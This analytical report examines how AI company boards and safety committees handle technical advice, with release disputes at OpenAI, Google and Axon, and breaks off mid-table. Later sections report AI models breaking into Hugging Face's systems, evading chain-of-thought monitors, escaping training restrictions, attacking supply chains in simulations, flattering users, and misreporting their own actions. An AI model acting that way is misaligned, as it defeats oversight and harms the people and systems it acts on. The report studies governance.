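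Adams and Ferreira's result depends on the chief executive controlling the board's information, so it does not imply that safety committees should be friendly. If evaluators can brief the committee directly, or if it must receive every Capabilities Report at the same time as management, the chief executive can withhold much less. Committees therefore need both independence and direct access to staff. A company that makes its committee stricter without giving it such access could leave it knowing less than before.

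Another possibility is to have one board advise management and another supervise it. Adams and Ferreira also use their theory to compare such dual systems with single boards. If the two boards were really separate, a chief executive could seek advice from one without alerting the other. OpenAI's two boards share nearly all their directors, so a chief executive who confides in the company's board has told most of the people who could overrule the decision.

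Later work makes the case for friendly boards more conditional. *Biased Boards* (Baldenius, Meng and Qiu, 2016), a theory of investment decisions, finds that a board partly aligned with the chief executive is best when the chief executive knows much more than the directors and the board cannot commit itself in advance. A board that can commit itself does better to oppose the chief executive's bias. A safety committee could commit itself by announcing that it will not approve any release until it has seen certain evidence. The chief executive would then have to produce that evidence even for hostile directors. The rule is useful only if the committee keeps to it when a rival has just released a better system.

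### How much weight people give to advice

All these theories assume that people give advice the weight it deserves, but experiments suggest that most people give it too little. In the usual design, a participant estimates a quantity, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final answer. The "weight of advice" is how far the participant moved toward the adviser's estimate, divided by the gap between the two initial estimates. Suppose a director first puts the chance of serious misuse at 10%, an evaluator puts it at 30%, and the director settles on 18%. The director has moved 8 of the 20 points between them, so the weight of advice is 0.4.

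*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 346 results from 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 39% of the way from their own estimate towards the adviser's, a weight of 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42). Moving halfway would be better if the two estimates were independent and equally good, because averaging them cancels out some of the errors. When the adviser clearly knows more, the right weight is higher still. A director who has read a summary should presumably move more than halfway towards the view of an evaluator who has spent weeks testing the system.

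Participants took account of what they knew about the adviser. They gave a weight of 0.32 to advisers whose description suggested poor advice, 0.37 to those with a neutral description, and 0.48 to apparent experts. The expert figure may be too high, because studies that find a strong effect are easier to publish. After correcting for this, Bailey and colleagues estimated it at 0.41, which means that people typically move less than halfway towards the adviser's view even when they recognise the adviser as an expert.

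These differences reflect how the adviser was described, and descriptions can be wrong. A famous chief scientist's advice may get more weight than that of an unknown tester with better evidence. Bailey and colleagues left the advice's actual accuracy out of their main comparison because they could code it for only 35% of the results. When participants had only a neutral description of the adviser, they gave more weight to advice on subjective or uncertain questions (0.55) than on questions with a definite answer (0.35). This is mildly encouraging for people who advise on AI risk, where few questions have a definite answer.

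Directors might differ from these participants in several ways. In 111 of the 129 datasets, the advice came through a computer, and participants met the adviser face to face in only two. Bailey and colleagues excluded decisions by pairs and groups, but a board decides as a group. A board also usually chooses between options, such as a full release and a limited one, rather than adjusting a number. The standard formula also hides outright rejection, because researchers normally record a weight of zero for a participant who moves away from the advice.

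The average also hides a lot of variation. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites an earlier observation that participants may be using a mixture of strategies rather than blending the two estimates each time. If four directors out of ten accepted an evaluator's figure completely and the other six ignored it, the average weight would be 0.4, even though no director had blended the two estimates. The evaluator would need to know which directors had accepted the figure, since a better explanation might not help with them.

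People seem to give advice too little weight even when they have more information about the adviser. In the 2026 experiments reported in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, participants received feedback after every answer, and in one experiment the researchers told them how accurate they and their adviser were. Participants adjusted sensibly to better and worse advisers, and advice improved their answers. But they still trusted themselves too much with every type of adviser, and on average missed 13% of the possible gain in accuracy. That is a fairly small loss, but directors seldom get such clear feedback, because they may never learn whether a release they delayed would have caused harm.

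### Does power make people listen less?

The people who decide on AI releases are used to having power, and there is some evidence that power makes people less receptive to advice. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) reports four studies. In the first, 208 people about to start a business degree, most of them still working full-time, rated their own power over matters such as pay and hiring. About four co-workers of each participant then rated how open that participant was to other people's views.

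Participants who felt more powerful appeared slightly less open. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on power scored 0.12 standard deviations lower on openness, after adjusting for gender, how long the colleagues had worked together, and whether the co-workers considered the person a good leader. Without these adjustments, the correlation was −0.09, too weak to distinguish from chance. This is little evidence for a claim about chief executives, especially because the participants were 28 on average and had about seven people reporting to them.

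The second study found a larger effect. See and colleagues asked 63 students to guess the tuition fees at seven American universities, then showed them another student's answers, which were in fact correct to the nearest hundred dollars. For each extra point on a seven-point scale of how powerful they felt in general, students gave the advice about 0.06 less weight. The average weight was 0.45, so a student who scored two points above average for power would have given the advice roughly a quarter less weight than average.

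In both studies, people who felt powerful seemed to take less advice because they were surer of their own judgement. The last two studies manipulated participants' sense of power and again found that those with more power used less advice, which is better evidence that power itself was the cause. In the fourth, participants with more power also gave less accurate final answers. This suggests that an adviser should try to present evidence to a confident executive before the executive announces a view, because afterwards the adviser has to overcome that view as well as the executive's confidence.

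*Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2012), another well-known paper, tested the same idea in four experiments, but it is prudent not to rely on it for now. According to a co-author's statement on Many Co-Authors, Harvard Business School requested the retraction of a different paper that Francesca Gino had co-written, after an investigation found unexplained discrepancies in data she had collected and analysed. The statement does not concern the 2012 experiments.

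See and colleagues also found that people tended to rate co-workers they considered good leaders as open to advice. The same people gave both ratings, so they may have been generous to colleagues they liked. Still, the finding gives little support to the fear that leaders will look weak if they change course after hearing from an engineer.

### Why employees stay silent

Advisers may also keep their concerns to themselves. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) draws on interviews with 40 employees, 85% of whom recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with their bosses. Most often, they feared that others would see them negatively, for example as troublemakers, and that this would damage relationships they valued. Some also thought that speaking up would make no difference. The sample was small and the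 interviews relied on memory, so the 85% is a poor guide to how common silence is. But the reasons are plausible, and mostly concern everyday working life rather than the risk of being fired.

Legal protection from retaliation, such as California's SB 53 gives some staff, addresses the fear of losing a job or a promotion. It does little for an evaluator who worries that colleagues on the launch team will stop inviting them to meetings. An anonymous channel helps more with that worry, though in a team of six it may be easy to guess who used it.

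In a larger study, *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice* (2007), James Detert and Ethan Burris surveyed 3,149 employees and 223 managers at a restaurant chain. Employees suggested improvements more often when they considered their manager open to ideas, apparently because they felt safer doing so. The link was strongest among the best-performing employees. If something similar happens at AI companies, a dismissive manager may lose the most valuable advice. However, this was a survey, so managers may have seemed more open partly because their staff already spoke up. Suggesting improvements at a restaurant is also less risky than telling an executive that a billion-dollar product is unsafe.

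Silence and filtering can look the same to a director, who hears nothing in either case, but they need different remedies. The Boeing manager with the "warning bells" spoke up, as did the engineers who opposed the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, but their objections stopped with managers below the people in charge. Encouraging staff to be braver would not have fixed that. Where staff are afraid to speak, though, a direct route to the board would not help much.

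AI evaluators are probably most tempted to stay silent when the evidence is ambiguous. An evaluator who has not shown that a system can design a working weapon, but cannot rule it out, may look alarmist for raising the concern and can easily justify waiting for more data. If the whole team waits, the decision-maker may take the lack of warnings as good news. Asking each evaluator privately for a probability before the meeting would avoid some of this, because nobody would have to volunteer an alarming view in front of colleagues.

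### What directors know about AI

A board's knowledge of AI affects what it can ask for and how much of the answer it understands. In Deloitte's 2025 survey of nearly 700 directors and executives around the world, *Governance of AI*, about two-thirds said their boards had limited or no knowledge or experience of AI. Roughly a third said AI was not on the board's agenda. Both figures had improved since the firm's previous survey. Deloitte sells advice on AI, so it has an interest in finding boards that need help. Respondents were also rating their own boards, and people who know little about AI may misjudge how much there is to know.

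Boards of companies that mostly buy or use AI now appear to discuss it fairly often but investigate it less. *Implementing AI Governance* (Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen, 2025) reports a National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD) survey of 211 respondents that covered the boards of American public companies.

| What the board has done | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Set aside agenda time to discuss AI | More than 62% |
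| Assessed how AI might disrupt the business | 23% |
| Carried out an audit of where the company uses AI | 21% |
| Approved an annual budget for AI projects | About 11% |

The third row is the most relevant to technical advice. A board that doesn't know where its company uses AI can't ask the right specialist about it. It may discuss AI every quarter without hearing about a recruitment tool that rejects good candidates. The survey did not measure who spoke in those discussions or how well they went, so the 62% could include both long sessions with the company's engineers and brief conversations about a competitor's chatbot. The NACD is an association for directors and has an interest in presenting board oversight as important and improvable. That probably matters less for the low figures, because they reflect poorly on its members.

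The guidance that accompanies the survey shows how boards can come to discount technical advice. Sandlin and colleagues advise boards to hear regularly from internal and external experts, and warn against "circular governance", in which the people being overseen set the terms of oversight. But they also list as a red flag any AI project that managers describe in technical terms without a clear business outcome. This is fair advice about wasteful projects, but applied to safety, it could lead directors to distrust an engineer who describes a fault precisely and prefer a manager who describes it vaguely in terms of revenue. An engineer would do well to explain the consequence for the company first, then the fault.

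Even a knowledgeable board depends on others for its facts. DeNicola, Berlin and Smilowitz of PwC observe in *Using AI in the Boardroom* that directors get nearly all their information from the management they oversee. They suggest that directors could use AI to summarise board papers, spot what is missing and compare management's claims with outside data. In a 2025 PwC survey of 556 directors, 35% said their boards already used AI in oversight. That figure includes uses as modest as preparing for meetings, and PwC sells services in this area.

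Such tools would probably help more with a company's finances, where outsiders publish plenty of comparable data, than with an unreleased AI system, where nearly all the evidence is inside the company. They also create a new opportunity for filtering. DeNicola and colleagues suggest that companies consider whether management should review the prompts that directors type. If it did, executives could see which weaknesses the board had noticed before the meeting, and a director who suspected management of hiding a test result couldn't ask the tool about it without management being able to read the question.

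## What happened when AI staff and safety committees objected to a release?

Much of the public evidence on how OpenAI has treated its safety reviewers comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded the company and now owns a competitor, xAI. Musk accused Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of abandoning its charitable mission to enrich themselves. In April and May 2026, former directors, executives and safety staff testified before a federal jury in Oakland about decisions that companies normally keep private.

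OpenAI won because the jury found, in less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted that finding on 18 May and dismissed his claims, and Musk said he would appeal. The verdict left most of the witnesses' disagreements unsettled, including whether Altman had misled colleagues about a safety review. The testimony is still stronger evidence than an anonymous leak, because the witnesses were under oath and the other side's lawyers could question them. But several witnesses may have been biased because they had fallen out with Altman, and Altman because he was defending his company.

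### Three early disputes at OpenAI

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who was then one of its directors, said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that nobody had told the board in advance and that the directors found out on Twitter. By her account, then, the directors had no chance to question the launch beforehand, even though they had the power to dismiss the chief executive.

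Altman replied at a United Nations conference that month that he strongly disagreed with Toner's recollection. He said ChatGPT had started as a low-key research preview, that the model behind it had already been available for about eight months, and that the company had discussed its release plans with the board. Both accounts could be accurate, since the directors may have heard about a gradual programme of releases without hearing that a chat version of an existing model would appear that week. Altman's account also explains why management might have seen nothing worth reporting, but that judgement relied on a forecast that ChatGPT would be a minor product, which proved badly wrong.

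Around the same time, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review OpenAI's models before release, but it had not yet reviewed this one. NeuronFeed's *Musk lawsuit puts OpenAI safety practices under legal scrutiny* reports that Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, described the episode at the trial. She did not consider the model a huge risk. But according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, she thought the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

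This is the best supported of the early disputes, because Microsoft has largely conceded it. In June 2024 the company denied to the *New York Times* that the Indian tests had used GPT-4. It then acknowledged that small tests had included an early version, and that the DSB had approved them only afterwards. OpenAI's directors apparently heard about the lapse by chance. In *The Optimist* (2025), the journalist Keach Hagey writes that an employee told one of them about it in a corridor, after a six-hour board meeting at which neither Altman nor Brockman had mentioned it.

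Hagey also reports that Altman told the board that winter that the DSB had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the documents and found that the DSB had approved only one. The check required no technical knowledge, which is a good argument for giving directors the reviewers' documents as well as management's summary.

The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023, is mostly about what Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Murati testified that Altman had said the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the internal safety board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Hagey identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo and writes that when Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, he said he had given no such clearance. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended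 that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without any safety review, Piedmont Exedra reported.

Murati's accusation could be true even if Molo's is false, since Altman might have misdescribed the lawyers' advice even though the DSB reviewed the model. He might also have misunderstood the advice. Murati was senior enough to ask the lawyer directly, which an evaluator several levels below her could hardly have done. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, told the jury that a board should not tolerate such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Molo had asked him to assume the facts, so his opinion is not evidence that they were true.

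Altman rejected the general charge of dishonesty, testifying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). According to KTVU, he said he had not been trying to deceive the board and felt bad about the misunderstandings.

By the autumn of 2023 several people close to the decisions no longer believed what Altman told them. Murati was concerned that he would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, wrote the directors a memo alleging a "consistent pattern of lying". Tasha McCauley, another director, testified that the board had real doubts about whether it could trust the information Altman gave it. Toner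 said that the directors dismissed Altman that November partly because he resisted their oversight.

The directors had used a board's strongest power over its chief executive, but the dismissal lasted only a few days. Sutskever signed a letter supporting Altman's return because, he testified, he wanted to save the company from destruction. Toner and McCauley left the board, and Campbell was concerned that the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience.

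The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the chief executive's dismissal for OpenAI and concluded in 2024 that it came from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety. The dismissal is therefore not an example of a safety committee stopping a release. Still, distrust and safety concerns are hard to separate in practice, because a board that relies on the chief executive to learn whether a model has passed its safety review can't judge the model's safety once it stops trusting what the executive reports.

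### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained what had gone wrong and was unusually frank about how it had weighed the advice it received.

The new version had done well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who try out each model by hand felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at that stage of its process. The decision-makers knew about the testers' unease and went ahead because users had responded well.

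The update began to reach the public on 24 April. By 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started to restore the previous version the next day.

The testers could comment on the update but could not hold it back, and their comments were vague. A company that delayed every update that struck somebody as odd would delay many harmless ones. OpenAI has not said how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so this case is a poor guide to how much weight such doubts deserve. But the trial measured whether users liked the model, and people tend to like flattery, so the model's flattery may have contributed to the favourable figures, a flaw that the testers' impressions did not share. OpenAI had made the flattery worse during training by adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down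 ratings.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat faults such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if user trials looked good and the only evidence of a fault was a proxy measure or a tester's judgement. It also planned to give manual testing more weight, add tests for sycophancy, and let some users try models in an optional early phase. These changes strengthened the testers' evidence but did not give testers the authority to decide on a launch.

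OpenAI's account is good evidence of what happened, since a company has little reason to invent such a mistake. But it does not name whoever made the decision, and it gives only management's view of how clearly the testers had expressed themselves.

### Google's release of Bard

Two years earlier, some of Google's employees had been much blunter about Bard, the chatbot the company hurried out in response to ChatGPT. Davey Alba and Julia Love reported for Bloomberg in *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) that one tester called Bard a pathological liar and another found that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash. In February 2023 an employee pleaded with Google not to launch Bard in a post on an internal message board, which nearly 7,000 colleagues saw.

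Google also had a formal review. Members of its AI governance team concluded in a risk evaluation that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. According to Alba and Love's sources, the team's leader, Jen Gennai, overruled them, and Google opened Bard to the public in March.

Gennai disputed this description. She said she had added risks to the reviewers' list and passed the analysis to a group of senior leaders from product, research and business, who decided that a limited, experimental launch was appropriate, with stronger safeguards and suitable warnings. Google said it was continuing to invest in the teams that apply its AI principles.

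If Gennai is right, the reviewers' evidence reached the people who made the decision, and it may have influenced the terms of the launch. Google called Bard an experiment and made people join a waiting list. But the company might have chosen those terms anyway, because they also protected its reputation if the chatbot made embarrassing mistakes. Her account also doesn't establish that the leaders saw the reviewers' conclusion that Bard was not ready, since a manager can pass on every risk in a report but leave out its recommendations.

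Alba and Love spoke to 18 current and former employees and saw internal documents, and Google confirmed the outline of their story in its reply. The evidence that staff objected is therefore strong, though there is weaker evidence that one manager overrode them.

### The delays that OpenAI's safety committee requested

Zico Kolter's testimony is the fullest public account of how OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has used its power over releases. He said the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that its questions had caused other delays. He also said it had met no pushback, according to Not For Private Gain, which cites the court transcript.

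Kolter gave this evidence on 12 May 2026, so both requests must have come before then, and neither concerned the Astra models that OpenAI dealt with later that year. The requests probably came after he joined the board in August 2024. OpenAI released more than a dozen models between those dates and has not said which two the requests concerned.

The lack of pushback could mean that executives accept the committee's authority, or that the committee asked only for delays that caused the company little trouble. In Kolter's testimony, "delay" could mean a week's wait for one more test result or a three-month postponement of a major launch.

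Kolter testified for the defence in a case about whether OpenAI had put profit first, and he said that in his experience it had not. That is a reason to be cautious about his general impressions, but less of a reason to doubt the number, since he was under oath and it could be checked against the committee's own minutes. He also told the court that about 200 people worked on safety at the company. It is not known whether any of them prompted the two requests. Kolter is an AI researcher himself and may have noticed gaps in the evidence without staff pointing them out.

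### What did the committee know before the Hugging Face incident?

The public does not know what the SSC had heard about earlier problems by the time OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026.

The committee could not have heard about the break-in straight away, because OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had announced the attack. But the committee could have heard about earlier warnings. OpenAI's responders had seen no need to stop the June evaluation, and a week later the agents crashed an internal server. The company repaired the server and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. One employee said afterwards that related incidents had been happening for a while.

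The decision to resume testing was the committee's clearest opportunity to step in. If nobody told the directors about it, the remedy would be a rule that sends incidents to the committee. If they knew and let the tests continue, the weakness lay in the committee's judgement or its ability to question what management said, and the remedy would be more expertise or full-time staff. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose what it told the SSC and what the committee did in response.

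Two months before the incident, Bret Taylor, who chairs both of OpenAI's boards, testified in court that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". This hints at how the directors saw their job, and Not For Private Gain finds it worrying because the SSC belongs to the nonprofit. But the remark may mean less than it seems to, because Taylor was answering a question about whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, and the company does do that work.

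### Clearing GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published much of the evidence behind its September 2026 release of GPT-6 Astra, and none of it suggests that anyone inside the company objected. In the testers' most alarming findings, Astra discovered unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. These results led OpenAI to designate the model Critical.

Other results supported a release. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also built a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, of whether a model would attack the security systems around it instead of solving its task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

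Developers supervise models partly by reading their chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI reported that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information there, and that it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI released the model anyway, saying that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall and that the company was still investigating the trend.

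OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company delayed Astra's development and launch, and paused internal work with the model where that work did not meet the new safeguards. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that only a limited set of organisations could use Astra on launch day, and that paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers were due to get access within days.

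OpenAI does not name the person or committee that cleared the model in its announcements. It says "we believe" the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The Safety Advisory Group applies the "sufficiently minimize" standard, so it very probably made a recommendation. If the SSC has to approve releases, as Not For Private Gain interprets the agreements, it must have approved this one, but the company has not confirmed that it did.

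New evidence soon made the decision look more questionable. On 9 September OpenAI revised the system card to stress that seeing no failures in its alignment tests did not prove the model was reliable. On 28 September the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, published the results of its own simulations. Astra, which OpenAI had called its most aligned model to date, carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in these simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol.

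This does not prove that OpenAI should have held the model back. Jackson notes that Astra often seemed to know it was in a simulation. The head of the AISI team that ran the tests still found the behaviour concerning, partly because the model attacked targets it had described as real. The case does show that a company can run many careful tests and reach a reassuring conclusion that someone else's test contradicts. An internal adviser who had doubts about Astra in August would have had much less evidence for them than an outsider had a month later.

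### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

On the day AISI published its results, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI's safety team had found that the model sometimes continued tasks without asking the user's permission, relied on outside tools when this was unsafe, and inaccurately described what it had done.

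The model was less likely than earlier ones to give up when a task became difficult, a behavior OpenAI calls laziness. CBS News reported that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, described a trade-off between persistence and staying within the limits of a task. Somebody therefore had to judge whether the added persistence justified the weaker adherence to limits. A product team could reasonably have argued that it did, but no public evidence shows whether one made that argument.

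It is also not public who made the final decision. Jain gave the reasons for it, but the reports attribute it only to OpenAI. OpenAI has not said whether the chief executive made the decision on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, which would be the normal process under its framework. The SSC may have halted the release, asked a question that led management to abandon it, or only been told of the decision. Jackson calls the decision "seemingly unilateral", meaning that the company made it without a regulator.

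The usual procedure may not have applied, because the framework mainly covers dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattack, and OpenAI said it objected to the model's behaviour. However, the company had argued before Astra's launch that a model with such skills needs a very high standard of alignment, because it could do serious harm without any malicious user. On that view, misbehaviour that would be a nuisance in a weaker model counts as a failed safeguard in a stronger one. The decision also fits OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o episode to let faults such as deception block a launch, though Jain did not mention that promise in the reported remarks.

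A recent incident probably made it easier for the safety team to prevail. Days earlier, OpenAI had revealed that a different model had got around its restrictions during training on 20 September and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and the run ended about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then suspended training, evaluations and some other work with its most powerful models until it had taken further precautions. In the following weeks, even an executive who thought the test results were tolerable would have found it hard to defend launching a model that exceeded its instructions.

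OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest public example of safety findings stopping a release, but its effect was limited. According to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing the model internally, and it planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model. Most of the company's recent incidents had happened during internal work, before any customer had access, so withholding a model from the public does little to reduce that kind of risk.

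### Which disputes become public

The table compares the episodes. "Strong" evidence means that the organisation responsible has confirmed the main facts.

| Episode | Who objected or was left out | Their authority | What the decision-maker knew | Outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | OpenAI's directors | Could dismiss the chief executive | Disputed, as Altman says the board had discussed release plans | Launched | Moderate, with conflicting recollections |
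| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | The Deployment Safety Board | Reviewed models before release | Unclear who at OpenAI knew beforehand | Test went ahead, with approval afterwards | Strong that the review came late |
| Bard, March 2023 | Google's risk reviewers and other staff | Could advise | Senior leaders had a list of risks, but may not have seen the reviewers' conclusion | Launched as an experiment | Strong on the objections, disputed on who overruled them |
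| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | The Deployment Safety Board, according to Murati | Reviewed models before release | Altman wrongly claimed legal clearance, according to Murati | Launched | Sworn testimony, with a general denial from Altman |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Expert testers | Could advise | The testers' unease and the favourable figures | Launched, then withdrawn within days | Strong, but only from OpenAI |
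| Two unnamed models, by May 2026 | The Safety and Security Committee | Could delay a release | Unknown | Formal requests for delay, with no pushback | Sworn testimony without details |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Nobody, as far as is known | Not applicable | Critical cyber skills, stronger safeguards, weaker monitoring | Delayed, then launched with limits | Strong on the tests, nothing on who decided |
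| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | The safety team found the faults | Unclear in this case | Poor results on permission and honesty | Withheld | Strong on the outcome, nothing on who decided |

These rows can't be used to estimate how often technical advisers succeed. Disputes become public when someone sues, leaks or resigns, or when a company decides to announce them. Former employees and directors, some of whom were dismissed, are freer to talk than the people who stayed, and have more reason to remember the arguments they lost. Nobody is left with a grievance when management quietly accepts an objection in a meeting, or when an evaluator drops one after talking to a colleague, so the missing cases include both successes and failures.

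False alarms are also missing from the public record, because people rarely leak a memo in which a tester warned of a disaster that never happened. As a result, the objectors in the record seem to have better judgment than objectors in general probably do.

The table contains at least six episodes from OpenAI and none from Anthropic, perhaps mainly because Musk sued OpenAI. ITPro reports that Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos model to approved organisations instead of releasing it publicly, but not who inside the company argued for that or whether anyone argued against it.

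In the table, OpenAI's reviewers were left out in 2022 and 2023, but by 2026 they were delaying releases and helping to stop one. Some of this apparent improvement is probably real, because the company now has a committee with power over releases and gave up a launch that customers wanted. But the accounts of the early episodes come mainly from the company's critics, while those of the later ones come mainly from the company and a witness for its defence. Someone who has since left OpenAI might describe 2026 in terms closer to the earlier accounts.

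When Christiano joined the SSC, he wrote that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. OpenAI could start to make the committee's own record verifiable by naming the two models the committee asked to delay.

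## How much influence do outside experts have on AI companies?

The testers and committee members in these disputes mostly worked for the company or sat on its boards. Companies also take advice from outsiders, who depend less on the chief executive for their careers but usually see less of the evidence. Some sit on standing panels that comment on products, and others work inside the company for a few weeks or months as embedded evaluators.

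### ChatGPT's adult mode

In October 2025, OpenAI introduced a council of outside experts on wellbeing and AI. A few hours later, Sam Altman announced on X that adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, Altman had not warned OpenAI's staff. The company planned to launch this "adult mode" in December, then postponed it to the first quarter of 2026.

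OpenAI briefed the council on its progress in January. All eight members objected, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. (Engadget and The Decoder both rely on reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*.) The members warned that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways to reach the feature. One member mentioned users who had died by suicide after growing attached to ChatGPT. But the company had already told the council that it intended to go ahead despite their concerns, so management had largely made the decision before the members objected.

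The warning about minors was well founded. OpenAI planned to estimate users' ages with AI instead of checking their identity, and at one point its system mistook about 12% of minors for adults. Roughly 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week, so that error rate could have let in about 12 million. OpenAI replied that its system performed as well as others in the industry and that none would ever be foolproof.

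Employees also raised concerns about compulsive use and about users replacing real relationships with the chatbot. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reported that when engineers trained models on sexual material, the models also produced scenes of illegal acts that were hard to filter out. In early March OpenAI postponed the launch of adult mode again, saying that other work mattered to more users and that the feature was still coming. On 25 March the *Financial Times* reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely.

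The council unanimously opposed the project in January but did not stop it. By March, OpenAI had several other reasons to give it up. Some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside", and Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* reported that a scandal over illegal sexual images from xAI's chatbot Grok had alarmed investors. OpenAI also faced at least eight lawsuits that blamed ChatGPT for users' deaths. It was cutting back on consumer products too, and closed its video generator, Sora, in the same week.

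The best evidence for the council's influence is the reason OpenAI gave for the halt. The company said it wanted to do long-term research on the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachments before deciding, which was close to the council's first warning. A faulty age filter or a weak business case would not have required such research. Still, employees had raised similar concerns, and a company may prefer to cite its most respectable reason. The timing also suggests that publicity contributed to the halt, because newspapers reported the council's opposition after the March postponement and before the final decision. The council probably strengthened the case for stopping, but OpenAI might well have stopped without it.

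### Panels at Axon and Google

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, accepted its ethics board's advice on one product and went against it on another. The board, set up in 2018, concluded in its first report in June 2019 that facial recognition was not yet reliable enough to justify putting it on body cameras. Axon agreed not to sell it for that purpose. This advice was fairly easy to follow, since Axon was giving up a possible product and not an existing one. In December 2025, however, the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, were testing Axon body cameras with facial recognition.

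The second dispute concerned drones armed with Tasers. According to the statement that members published when they resigned, the board had voted 8 to 4 in the spring of 2022 against even a small police trial. Knowing that Axon might go ahead anyway, the board also specified the controls that a responsible trial would need. On 2 June, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it was developing armed drones to station in schools and other public places. Members had pleaded with the company not to announce this plan, which was much larger than the one the board had rejected.

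Nine of the twelve members resigned. Axon paused the project within days of announcing it, around the time the resignations became public. The resignations seem to have achieved more than the vote did, though the company was also under pressure from wide public criticism of the plan.

In March 2019 Google named eight people to a council on AI ethics, but dissolved it about a week later, before it had met or given any advice. More than 2,000 employees had signed a petition against one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender rights and immigration. The episode shows that employees could influence Google's choice of advisers, but it doesn't show what the advisers themselves could have done.

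### What the companies promised embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators are meant to examine a company's systems themselves, whereas ethics panels mostly see what management decides to show them. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access" to the company's systems, according to The Tribune's *Must slow the pace down* (2026). The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept to its safety measures, report on incidents and assess models' alignment during training. Altman quickly pledged to adopt the idea of "independent evaluators with employee-like access", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*.

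On 16 November OpenAI signed its first agreements, with four organisations that test or study AI models. The table is based on the terms Mowshowitz collected and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

| Evaluator | What it examines first | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | A team of six for four months, with a list of approved staff contacts |
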